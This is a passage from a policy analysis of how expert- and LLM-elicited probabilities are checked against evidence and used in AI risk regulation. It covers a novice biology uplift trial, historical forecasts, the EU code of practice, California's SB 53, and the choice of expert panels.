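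Modellers can also rerun an LLM panel whenever the evidence or assumptions change. Lorenz and Fritz did this with the 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level, adding observations made after the original experts had answered. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11–28%. The rerun shows that updating is easy, but not that the new estimates are better. The added observations differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1–0.2 mm, less than their margins of error, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change was right.

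Modellers should rerun a panel of language models several times with the old evidence before attributing a change in its estimates to new evidence. In Kauk's study, stable differences between models and their reasoning settings accounted for only 54% of the variation in single answers, and differences between runs accounted for the rest. Averaging five runs raised the stable share to 85%.

If modellers use LLM estimates in a final risk figure, they should report them separately from the human estimates, as SaferAI did for ransomware. Pooling five answers from one language model with nine from human experts, as if there were 14 experts, would give the model more than a third of the weight.

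## Can elicited probabilities stand in for missing frequency data?

Elicited probabilities can fill a gap in a calculation. However, counting more cases makes a frequency more accurate and can prove an earlier estimate wrong, whereas asking more experts does neither for an elicited probability. Researchers have nevertheless checked a few forecasts about AI and about catastrophes, and found both large overestimates and large underestimates.

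### What more cases add

If investigators observe n independent attacks and a share p of them succeed, the standard error of that share is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

If 20 of 40 attacks succeed, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 35% and 65%. With 2,000 successes in 4,000 attacks, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. An analyst who had estimated 20% would already have good reason to doubt that figure after the first 40 attacks.

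Enlarging a panel of experts doesn't have this effect, because their shared errors remain.

### What quiet years show

Even counting teaches us little about very rare events. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the Forecasting Research Institute's medians without and with a strong AI capability. If no such epidemic happens, the evidence favours the first person, but only slightly:

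| Years without an epidemic | Chance of this at 0.3% a year | Chance of this at 1.5% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 |
| 190 | 57% | 6% | 10 |

Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would be only 53% confident in the lower one after ten years without an event. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe over ten years of AI progress, let alone 190.

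An epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, and it would take about 133 years without one to cancel that out. A panel that badly underestimates the risk will therefore usually look right for decades.

Years without an epidemic are evidence against very high estimates. If the risk were 20% a year, the chance of ten such years in a row would be only 11%, about a ninth of what it would be if the risk were 0.3% a year.

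### Forecasts of terrorism from 2005

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 completed it. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gives these estimates for an attack somewhere in the world:

| | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Median 10%, mean 16.4% | Median 20%, mean 29.2% |
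| Radiological attack | Median 25%, mean 27.1% | Median and mean 40% |

Neither kind of attack happened in the following ten years. A forecast of 27.1% leaves a 73% chance that nothing happens, so a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was wrong to suggest that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid. If the two risks were independent, the ten-year medians gave a 48% chance of neither attack. A sceptic who put each risk at 1% would have given that outcome a 98% chance, so the absence of attacks favours the sceptic's estimates by only about 2 to 1.

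Lugar also suggested that the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He inferred these figures from the separate answers. The 70% forecast is hard to score because the outcome depends on whether chemical attacks in a civil war count, such as the sarin attack that killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013.

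The survey's questions about new nuclear powers are more revealing because the errors in the forecasts can be measured. The median forecast was two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, and no other country had become a nuclear power by 2025. The five-year forecast was close, but the longer ones were much too high. Only three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear states.

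In December 2008, a US commission expected terrorists to attack with biological or nuclear weapons somewhere in the world within five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. No mass-casualty attack of either kind followed.

The warnings may have changed the outcome, so these failures don't necessarily show that the experts were alarmist. Almost four-fifths of Lugar's respondents wanted their countries to spend more on preventing proliferation. If such spending stopped an attack, the estimates could have been reasonable when the experts made them. Officials have also underestimated threats. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, senior US officials in 2001 were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, despite a stream of CIA warnings.

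Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against what had happened by 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. However, a single rare event can change how skilled forecasters appear. When the researchers recalculated the scores for histories that didn't happen, the specialists' advantage grew in the one where Iran acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and vanished in the one where there was a nuclear war.

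### Reactor estimates and later accidents

Nuclear power has a longer record. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of meltdown accidents was 0.7. Three had happened, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%.

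But the study covered American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. American reactors had run for about 3,600 reactor-years with one partial meltdown, which had a 16% chance under the estimate. The worldwide record suggests the estimate was too low, but the American record is more relevant and is too short to show much about the estimate's accuracy. The study's analysis of causes held up better. It had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island four years later.

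There will be less time to collect such a record for AI risk models, because newer AI systems replace the ones these models describe far sooner than reactors wear out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can check a single step much sooner than a whole scenario. From June to August 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work similar to building a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick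 the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. All three were completed by 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so they don't show that AI was useless. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated AI's effect on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

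The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attacker would face those obstacles, but might also have more than eight weeks.

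### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

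The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecasters' median of 27% for novices with AI was clearly too high. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 people with AI should have succeeded, but only four did. Their median of 12% for novices without AI is still plausible, since it implies nine successes and there were five. Together, the two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial didn't refute that part of the forecast, because 2.25 is within the trial's range of uncertainty.

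Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, yet the virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The virologists' main mistake was to overrate novices, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The ranking of the three groups is also uncertain. It held in more than 75% of the samples when the institute repeatedly redrew the forecasters at random, but no difference between groups was statistically significant.

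Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and reconsidered the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small revision was reasonable because the trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, while the outbreak forecast also covers skilled attackers and laboratory accidents, in a year when AI will be better. The forecasters did treat the trial as relevant, since their median probability of an outbreak would be 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without.

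### Would newer models do better?

The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A reanalysis of the original trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that those figures could be too low. It used participants' notebooks and conversations with AI to find out where the DNA assembly task went wrong.

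Of the 77 people with AI, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, and the notebooks showed that 27 used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count.

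Much of the difficulty was in planning, which AI should be good at. If all 60 people had received the right advice and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back.

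As of autumn 2026, the trial was still the main evidence on hands-on work. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* relies on it for laboratory tasks and contrasts it with a study of computer-only work, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). In that study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Larger studies aren't automatically more precise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a 527-team study of an unreleased model. The teams of non-specialists were split across four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and three experimental groups, so each group had an average of about 44 teams per field. By comparison, Active Site had 77 people in its AI group.

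The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise and run, according to a co-author writing for the AI evaluator METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The co-author proposes a trial every six months, with cheaper tests for each model released in between. That would eventually produce frequency data on one step, although each result would describe models already several months old.

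### The opposite error about AI progress

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but AI matched top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test sooner than they expected. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's first epidemic survey thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The two errors are about the same technology, since o3 was one of the models available in the Active Site trial. The model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet access to it and similar models didn't noticeably help novices finish the work. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt that the test result justified the fivefold increase in the experts' epidemic forecast, at least for novices. It is much weaker evidence about people who have laboratory training and can recognise bad advice.

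Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated AI progress. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then.

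Both groups greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Together with the laboratory trial, this might mean that forecasters are too pessimistic about what AI can do on a computer and too optimistic about physical work. There are too few cases to be confident, and Hong and colleagues point to a simpler explanation for their own trial, which is that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies.

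Superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial and worst on AI progress, so neither result justifies trusting one group on every question. Across all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than the simple rule of assuming nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat this rule.

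That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would score just as well on forecasts of catastrophes until one occurred. The institute also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views of the long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose view of those risks to believe.

### Could cybercrime losses in 2026 test SaferAI's model?

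Estimates of cybercrime losses should be easier to check than estimates for epidemics, because cybercrime happens often enough to produce frequencies, but yearly totals are a weak test. For ransomware against small companies, any yearly loss between $30 million and $1.7 billion would fit both SaferAI's range for the AI of October 2025 and its range for AI that solves the hardest test tasks. The ranges also describe average damage, so losses in a single year could fall outside them without proving the model wrong.

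The scenario is also narrower than any published statistic, so investigators would have to pick out the attacks that match it. And SaferAI assumed that defences would stay constant, but they changed in 2026.

Attributing part of the losses to AI would require at least three further kinds of information:

1. The number of attempts, including failures, to show whether AI led to more attacks or made each one more successful.
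2. Evidence of which tools the attackers used, from seized computers or AI companies' own logs.
3. An estimate of how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

The last is the hardest to get. Suppose there are 1,000 successful attacks in a year and investigators find that criminals used AI in 300 of them. If 240 of those would have succeeded anyway, AI caused the other 60 and raised the total by about 6%. Attributing all 300 to AI would suggest a rise of 43%. Investigators can't observe the 240, so someone has to estimate it, which again requires expert judgement.

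Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't wouldn't solve this by itself, because more capable groups may also adopt AI sooner. A sudden change in access, such as a company cutting off many criminal accounts, might be more useful if investigators could see what the groups using them did next.

SaferAI's ranking of its scenarios is easier to test than its dollar figures. The model's largest increase was for invoice fraud by lone amateurs, and the FBI publishes yearly losses from business email fraud. If those losses grew over several years no faster than losses from other cybercrime, that would count against the model. Faster growth would be weaker evidence in its favour, since it could have other causes.

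Modellers could also try backtesting, which means using a model to predict a past period and comparing the prediction with what happened. For example, they could use only data from before 2024, set AI's abilities to their 2024 level, and predict how each kind of attack would change. Human experts would find it hard to forget what happened next, and LLM estimators may have read about it in training. The modellers would also have to keep the test data out of the baseline. Otherwise the model could match the recorded losses simply because they had used those losses to set its inputs.

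### Which inputs can anyone check?

The parts of a risk model vary a great deal in how far evidence can replace judgement:

| Input | Available check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Success at one technical step | Trials with and without AI, or simulated attacks | Whether real attackers and defenders behave the same way |
| Baseline for a common crime | Police, insurance and company records | Failed and unreported attacks |
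| AI's effect on a common crime | Records of the tools used, with a comparison group | What would have happened without AI |
| Number of people who would attempt a mass attack | Known plots and intelligence records | Plots that nobody discovered |
| Yearly risk of an unprecedented catastrophe | Quiet years, which exclude only high estimates | Almost everything else |

Checking one input may do little for the total. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors. For two of them, the top of the 90% range is ten times the bottom, and for the third it is a hundred times. If the uncertainties are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the widths combine as

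√(1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.4 orders of magnitude,

so the range for the total spans a factor of about 280. A perfect measurement of one of the narrower factors would reduce that to about 170. A perfect measurement of the widest would reduce it to about 26.

In Righetti's model of lone attackers, the range for the radicalisation rate among science graduates spans a factor of 100, and no laboratory trial can narrow it. Repeating the Active Site trial would still be worthwhile because it would show when AI starts to make a practical difference.

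## Can regulators base decisions on these probabilities?

Regulators can reasonably use elicited probabilities to rank safeguards and to decide which AI models need closer review. A low estimate isn't enough on its own to justify approving a release, because it may reflect only who was on the panel or which scenarios the modellers left out. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to give a numerical probability.

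### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the act calls systemic risk. Companies can show they meet those duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which the European Commission has confirmed is adequate for that purpose. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*).

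The code's drafters expected its rules on systemic risk to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these companies agree to:

1. Develop scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.
2. Model the risk using methods that are at least "state of the art".
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin.
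5. Go ahead with the model only if it is.

The first three steps resemble SaferAI's method, but the estimate can be in words. A company can call a risk "moderate", or rate its probability "unlikely" and its impact "high". Giving ranges for the probability in percent and the damage in euros is optional. Expert panels are one of several optional sources of information.

Companies decide what risk is acceptable by defining tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates to these tiers. For the four risks the code singles out (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), an elicited probability can therefore supplement a capability threshold but not replace it.

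The code comes closest to requiring an elicited number in its rules on timing. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. These forecasts are much easier to check than forecasts of an epidemic, because they can be compared with when, or whether, the company builds the model.

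The safety margin must account for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". AI risk models have almost no such history, only a few checks such as the laboratory trial in which forecasters overestimated how well novices would do.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Officials can now ask a company what probability it meant by a "moderate" risk, but the code doesn't require companies to assign probabilities to risks.

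### What California asks for

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, along with summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

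*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as material, so two developers acting in good faith could set different thresholds, such as 0.1% and 5%.

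Existing risk models don't fit this definition well. A cyberattack counts only if the AI carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but in SaferAI's scenarios criminals direct the attacks. The single-incident rule also leaves out most ordinary cybercrime. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000 from each. Even if all 17 had paid the maximum, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the law's threshold.

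The epidemic studies come closer to California's definition, which covers expert-level help with a biological weapon. But their probabilities are for epidemics with more than 10,000 or 100,000 deaths. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall below the threshold in either study, so a developer couldn't simply copy the studies' probabilities into its assessment.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

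A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, specifies how much risk is too much, such as an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is too much.

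SaferAI's pilot shows how regulators could base decisions on these probabilities and how much the result could depend on the experts. Suppose a regulator decided that AI must not raise criminals' chance of creating malware from 25% to more than 40%. On the experts' average estimates, a model would first cross that limit when it could solve the puzzle that took the fastest human team four hours. On Group A's estimates alone, it would cross the limit at the 42-minute puzzle, while on Group B's, even solving the hardest puzzle would not be enough.

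The best-known risk threshold comes from aviation. Under American and European guidance for certifying large aircraft, a system failure that would cause a catastrophe should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived that figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a target of one in ten million per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. They assumed there were about 100 possible failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total.

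Test flights can't confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours, because one aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from tests and records of individual parts. AI regulators have no comparable accident record and no complete list of possible failures among which to divide an overall risk target. Unlike wear in aircraft parts, AI failures can also come from attackers who look for ways around safeguards. It is also unclear what unit a limit should apply to, since a limit per model would allow more total risk as companies released more models.

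AI companies' own thresholds are much vaguer. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of three companies' cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is a risk threshold without a number. OpenAI's describes capabilities, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The version of Anthropic's policy they examined, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had crossed either.

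None of this wording includes a probability. Developers may have calculated probabilities privately, since neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires them to publish such figures. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are approaching one.

### Testing a $100 billion limit

GovAI estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase caused by AI would add $100 billion, enough to reach the thresholds at which some companies say they would need more safeguards. The range for the existing total is $900 billion wide, nine times the increase that a test of those thresholds is supposed to detect.

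Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $100 billion a year on the damage a new model adds. Experts are asked how much the model would increase cybercrime, and their combined answers form a skewed distribution with a median of 15%, a mean of about 25% and a 95th percentile of about 78%. This table shows the added damage for three possible values of the existing total:

| Existing yearly cost | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding the limit |
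|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $78 billion | 3% |
| $500 billion | $75 billion | $125 billion | $390 billion | 39% |
| $1 trillion | $150 billion | $250 billion | $780 billion | 66% |

The experts' answers about AI are the same in every row, but the result changes with the existing cost. At GovAI's central figure of $500 billion, the model passes if the regulator uses the median and fails if it uses the mean or the 95th percentile. At $100 billion it passes on all three, and at $1 trillion it fails on all three.

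The regulator therefore has to specify which statistic the limit applies to, as well as a dollar amount. Using the 95th percentile would be strict. If the distribution kept the same shape and the existing cost were $500 billion, a model could pass only if the experts' median increase was below about 4%. Using the mean makes sense if the regulator wants to limit expected damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* places the choice of criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses the risk. That order matters here because someone who has already seen the table can pick the statistic that gives the result they want.

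The result can also depend on how damage is defined. About $100 billion of GovAI's total is spending on defence. If companies responded to a new model by spending another $100 billion on security, that spending would reach the limit even if it prevented any increase in crime. But if a regulator counted only losses reported to the FBI, which were $16.6 billion in 2024, those losses would have to rise about sevenfold before the increase reached $100 billion.

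SaferAI's models can't yet provide the percentage increase for such a test. Its scenario for ransomware against small companies has baseline damage of about $102 million a year, or 0.02% of GovAI's total. To estimate the overall increase, someone would have to judge how well the nine narrow scenarios represent the rest of cybercrime. The regulator also couldn't easily check the result later, because GovAI finds the data too incomplete to detect a gradual AI-driven increase directly.

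### Would it be safer to decide without numbers?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions "at this time" because the methods are new and have serious limitations. They still see reasons to publish the figures: specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree, and regulators could eventually use expected harm to set risk thresholds.

A regulator who refuses to use numbers still has to judge how likely a harm is. Suppose officials decide not to require a $30 million safeguard that would prevent a $100 billion epidemic. On these costs alone, their decision makes sense only if they think the chance of the epidemic is below 0.03%. If they never state that belief, nobody can challenge it, and they may not realise they hold it.

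This is a strong argument for stating probabilities, but it doesn't show that a particular panel's estimate is better than an official's unstated one. A published figure can also be given more weight than it deserves, because people may remember a risk of 1% without remembering that the answers ranged from 0.005% to 10%.

US nuclear regulators have faced this problem. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer regarded the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. An independent review had found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers still supported fault trees and event trees, which trace how accidents can happen, and the commission kept using them to find weaknesses in reactors.

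### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The closest precedent for AI misuse models had a worse reception. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents, using a long event tree with many probabilities supplied by experts. A National Academies committee reviewed it in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised against using it for decisions until the department had corrected the assessment's deficiencies.

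One criticism was that the assessment treated terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed probabilities, although terrorists can observe a country's defences and change their plans. To see why this matters, suppose attackers choose agent A 80% of the time and agent B 20% of the time. An attack with A would kill 10,000 people and one with B would kill 8,000, so the expected toll per attack is 9,600. A new vaccine then cuts deaths from A to 1,000:

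| | Expected deaths per attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vaccine | 9,600 | |
| With the vaccine, if attackers' choices stay the same | 2,400 | 75% |
| With the vaccine, if all attackers switch to B | 8,000 | 17% |

A model that holds attackers' choices fixed would greatly exaggerate the vaccine's benefit. It could lead the department to buy the wrong vaccine if another protected against both agents but looked less effective against A. AI risk models could make the same mistake when they evaluate safeguards. If a company blocks help with one kind of fraud, some criminals will switch to another, but a model that covers only the first kind would count the safeguard as a complete success.

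The committee also objected that the department presented each agent's risk only relative to the others. Readers could see which agent ranked first but not whether its risk was large enough to justify spending money on it. SaferAI's uplift ratios have the same drawback without the baseline damage.

### Who picks the panel, and who pays?

Suppose a regulator will approve a model only if the median estimate of some yearly risk is below 1%. Of twenty qualified experts, ten put the risk at 0.2% and ten at 3%. If the company can choose its own panel of five, it needs only three experts from the first group to get a median of 0.2%. Every expert could answer honestly, and the company could truthfully say that it had included both views.

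Choosing the five at random would prevent this manipulation but would make approval a matter of luck, since half of all possible panels have a median of 0.2%. Using the mean instead, about 15% of random panels would have a result below 1%. Asking all 20 experts would give a mean of 1.6% and show the regulator that the experts were split into two groups.

Under the EU code, an independent outside evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. Companies must also explain their choice of evaluators. These rules cover only people who test models or review security. The code mentions expert panels but sets no similar condition for them, so a company could recruit and pay the experts whose probabilities appear in its risk estimate.

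California's rules are looser. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The enacted law instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and to report to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

Jackson and colleagues report that some participants in their workshop wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, with outside evaluators free to challenge or extend them. This would use developers' knowledge of their own systems. But the same organisation shouldn't help build a risk model and later audit it, and Jackson and colleagues suggest studying whether assigning evaluators at random would reduce conflicts of interest.

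A regulator could also commission the estimates itself. SaferAI's estimates for one scenario cost $10,000, far less than developing a frontier model, but waiting eight weeks for the answers could delay a release. The regulator could avoid the delay by asking experts in advance about several possible test results, as SaferAI does, and by replacing the tests before new models solve them completely.

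An international body might be harder for one company or government to influence. Workshop participants discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which synthesises results from independently developed models. They pointed out that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower risk estimates. AI companies and the countries competing to lead in AI would have similar reasons to push estimates down.

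### Disclosure and the courts

Companies that sign the EU code must give the Commission's AI Office their full risk report by the time they release a model, apart from anything national security law requires them to remove. In some cases they can send an interim report first. The full report includes the results of their risk modelling, their assumptions and the conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. They must publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In California, developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, and the summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests.

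Some secrecy is justified, since attackers could use a detailed model of a biological attack to see which steps to work on. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying the amount of detail by audience, with the most sensitive material going only to trusted technical bodies. Participants in their workshop thought that a model's structure might often be more useful to share than its exact values. But outsiders who see only the structure can't tell whether the result depends on one expert's extreme estimates. Publishing the experts' anonymous estimates of the overall risk would let outsiders check this without describing how to carry out an attack.

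Companies also have a legal reason to avoid numbers. A developer that records a 1% chance of a disaster and releases the model anyway has created evidence for anyone who later sues. Calling the same risk "low" reduces the company's legal risk but is less useful to everyone else. Workshop participants proposed legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. SB 53 offers narrower protection by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

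Regulators' decisions can be challenged in court too. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene in workplaces because the regulator hadn't first shown that the existing risk was significant. The lead opinion gave one in a billion as an example of a clearly insignificant risk, and one in a thousand as an example of a risk a reasonable person might consider significant. Under that opinion, the regulator didn't need anything close to scientific certainty. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite incomplete evidence, but ruled that regulators can't act on a purely hypothetical risk.

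Neither case was about AI, and the American one depended on a particular workplace safety law. But they suggest that a regulator could defend a decision based on uncertain probabilities if it could show how the evidence led to them. It would help to have a record of the experts' reasons, their individual answers and how the regulator chose the experts. A company could still bring its own experts, and with estimates as far apart as those for epidemics, it could easily find qualified people who disagreed.

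### Ranking, reviewing and approving

Ranking safeguards requires the least accuracy. Suppose one safeguard would cut the number of attacks by 30% and another would cut their success rate by 10%. The first prevents three times as much harm whether the existing damage is $100 million or $10 billion. Errors in the estimate of existing damage cancel out because both safeguards reduce the same total. They don't cancel out when a regulator compares a safeguard against cybercrime with one against epidemics. Even a ranking within one scenario can be wrong if attackers respond differently to each safeguard.

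Regulators can also make good use of these probabilities in deciding whether to review a model more closely, because an unnecessary review does far less harm than a missed catastrophe. As with a cheap safeguard, experts who disagree widely about the risk could still all favour a review, so the regulator wouldn't have to settle their disagreement first. Companies that follow the EU code already have to identify conditions that would undermine their safety argument. They could include an independent panel's estimate rising above a stated level as one of those conditions, and have it trigger a review.

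Approving a release requires much stronger evidence. The regulator needs to know that the total risk, including the risk from attacks nobody modelled, is below some limit, so a lower bound isn't enough. A high estimate from a well-chosen panel can be a good reason to delay a release until the company provides more evidence. A low estimate should count towards approval only alongside capability tests, evidence that the safeguards work and a serious search for missing scenarios.

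Companies would be less willing to commission estimates if regulators could delay a release because of a high estimate but would do little to speed it up because of a low one. Regulators could avoid this by requiring estimates from every large developer, or by paying for the estimates and choosing the experts themselves.
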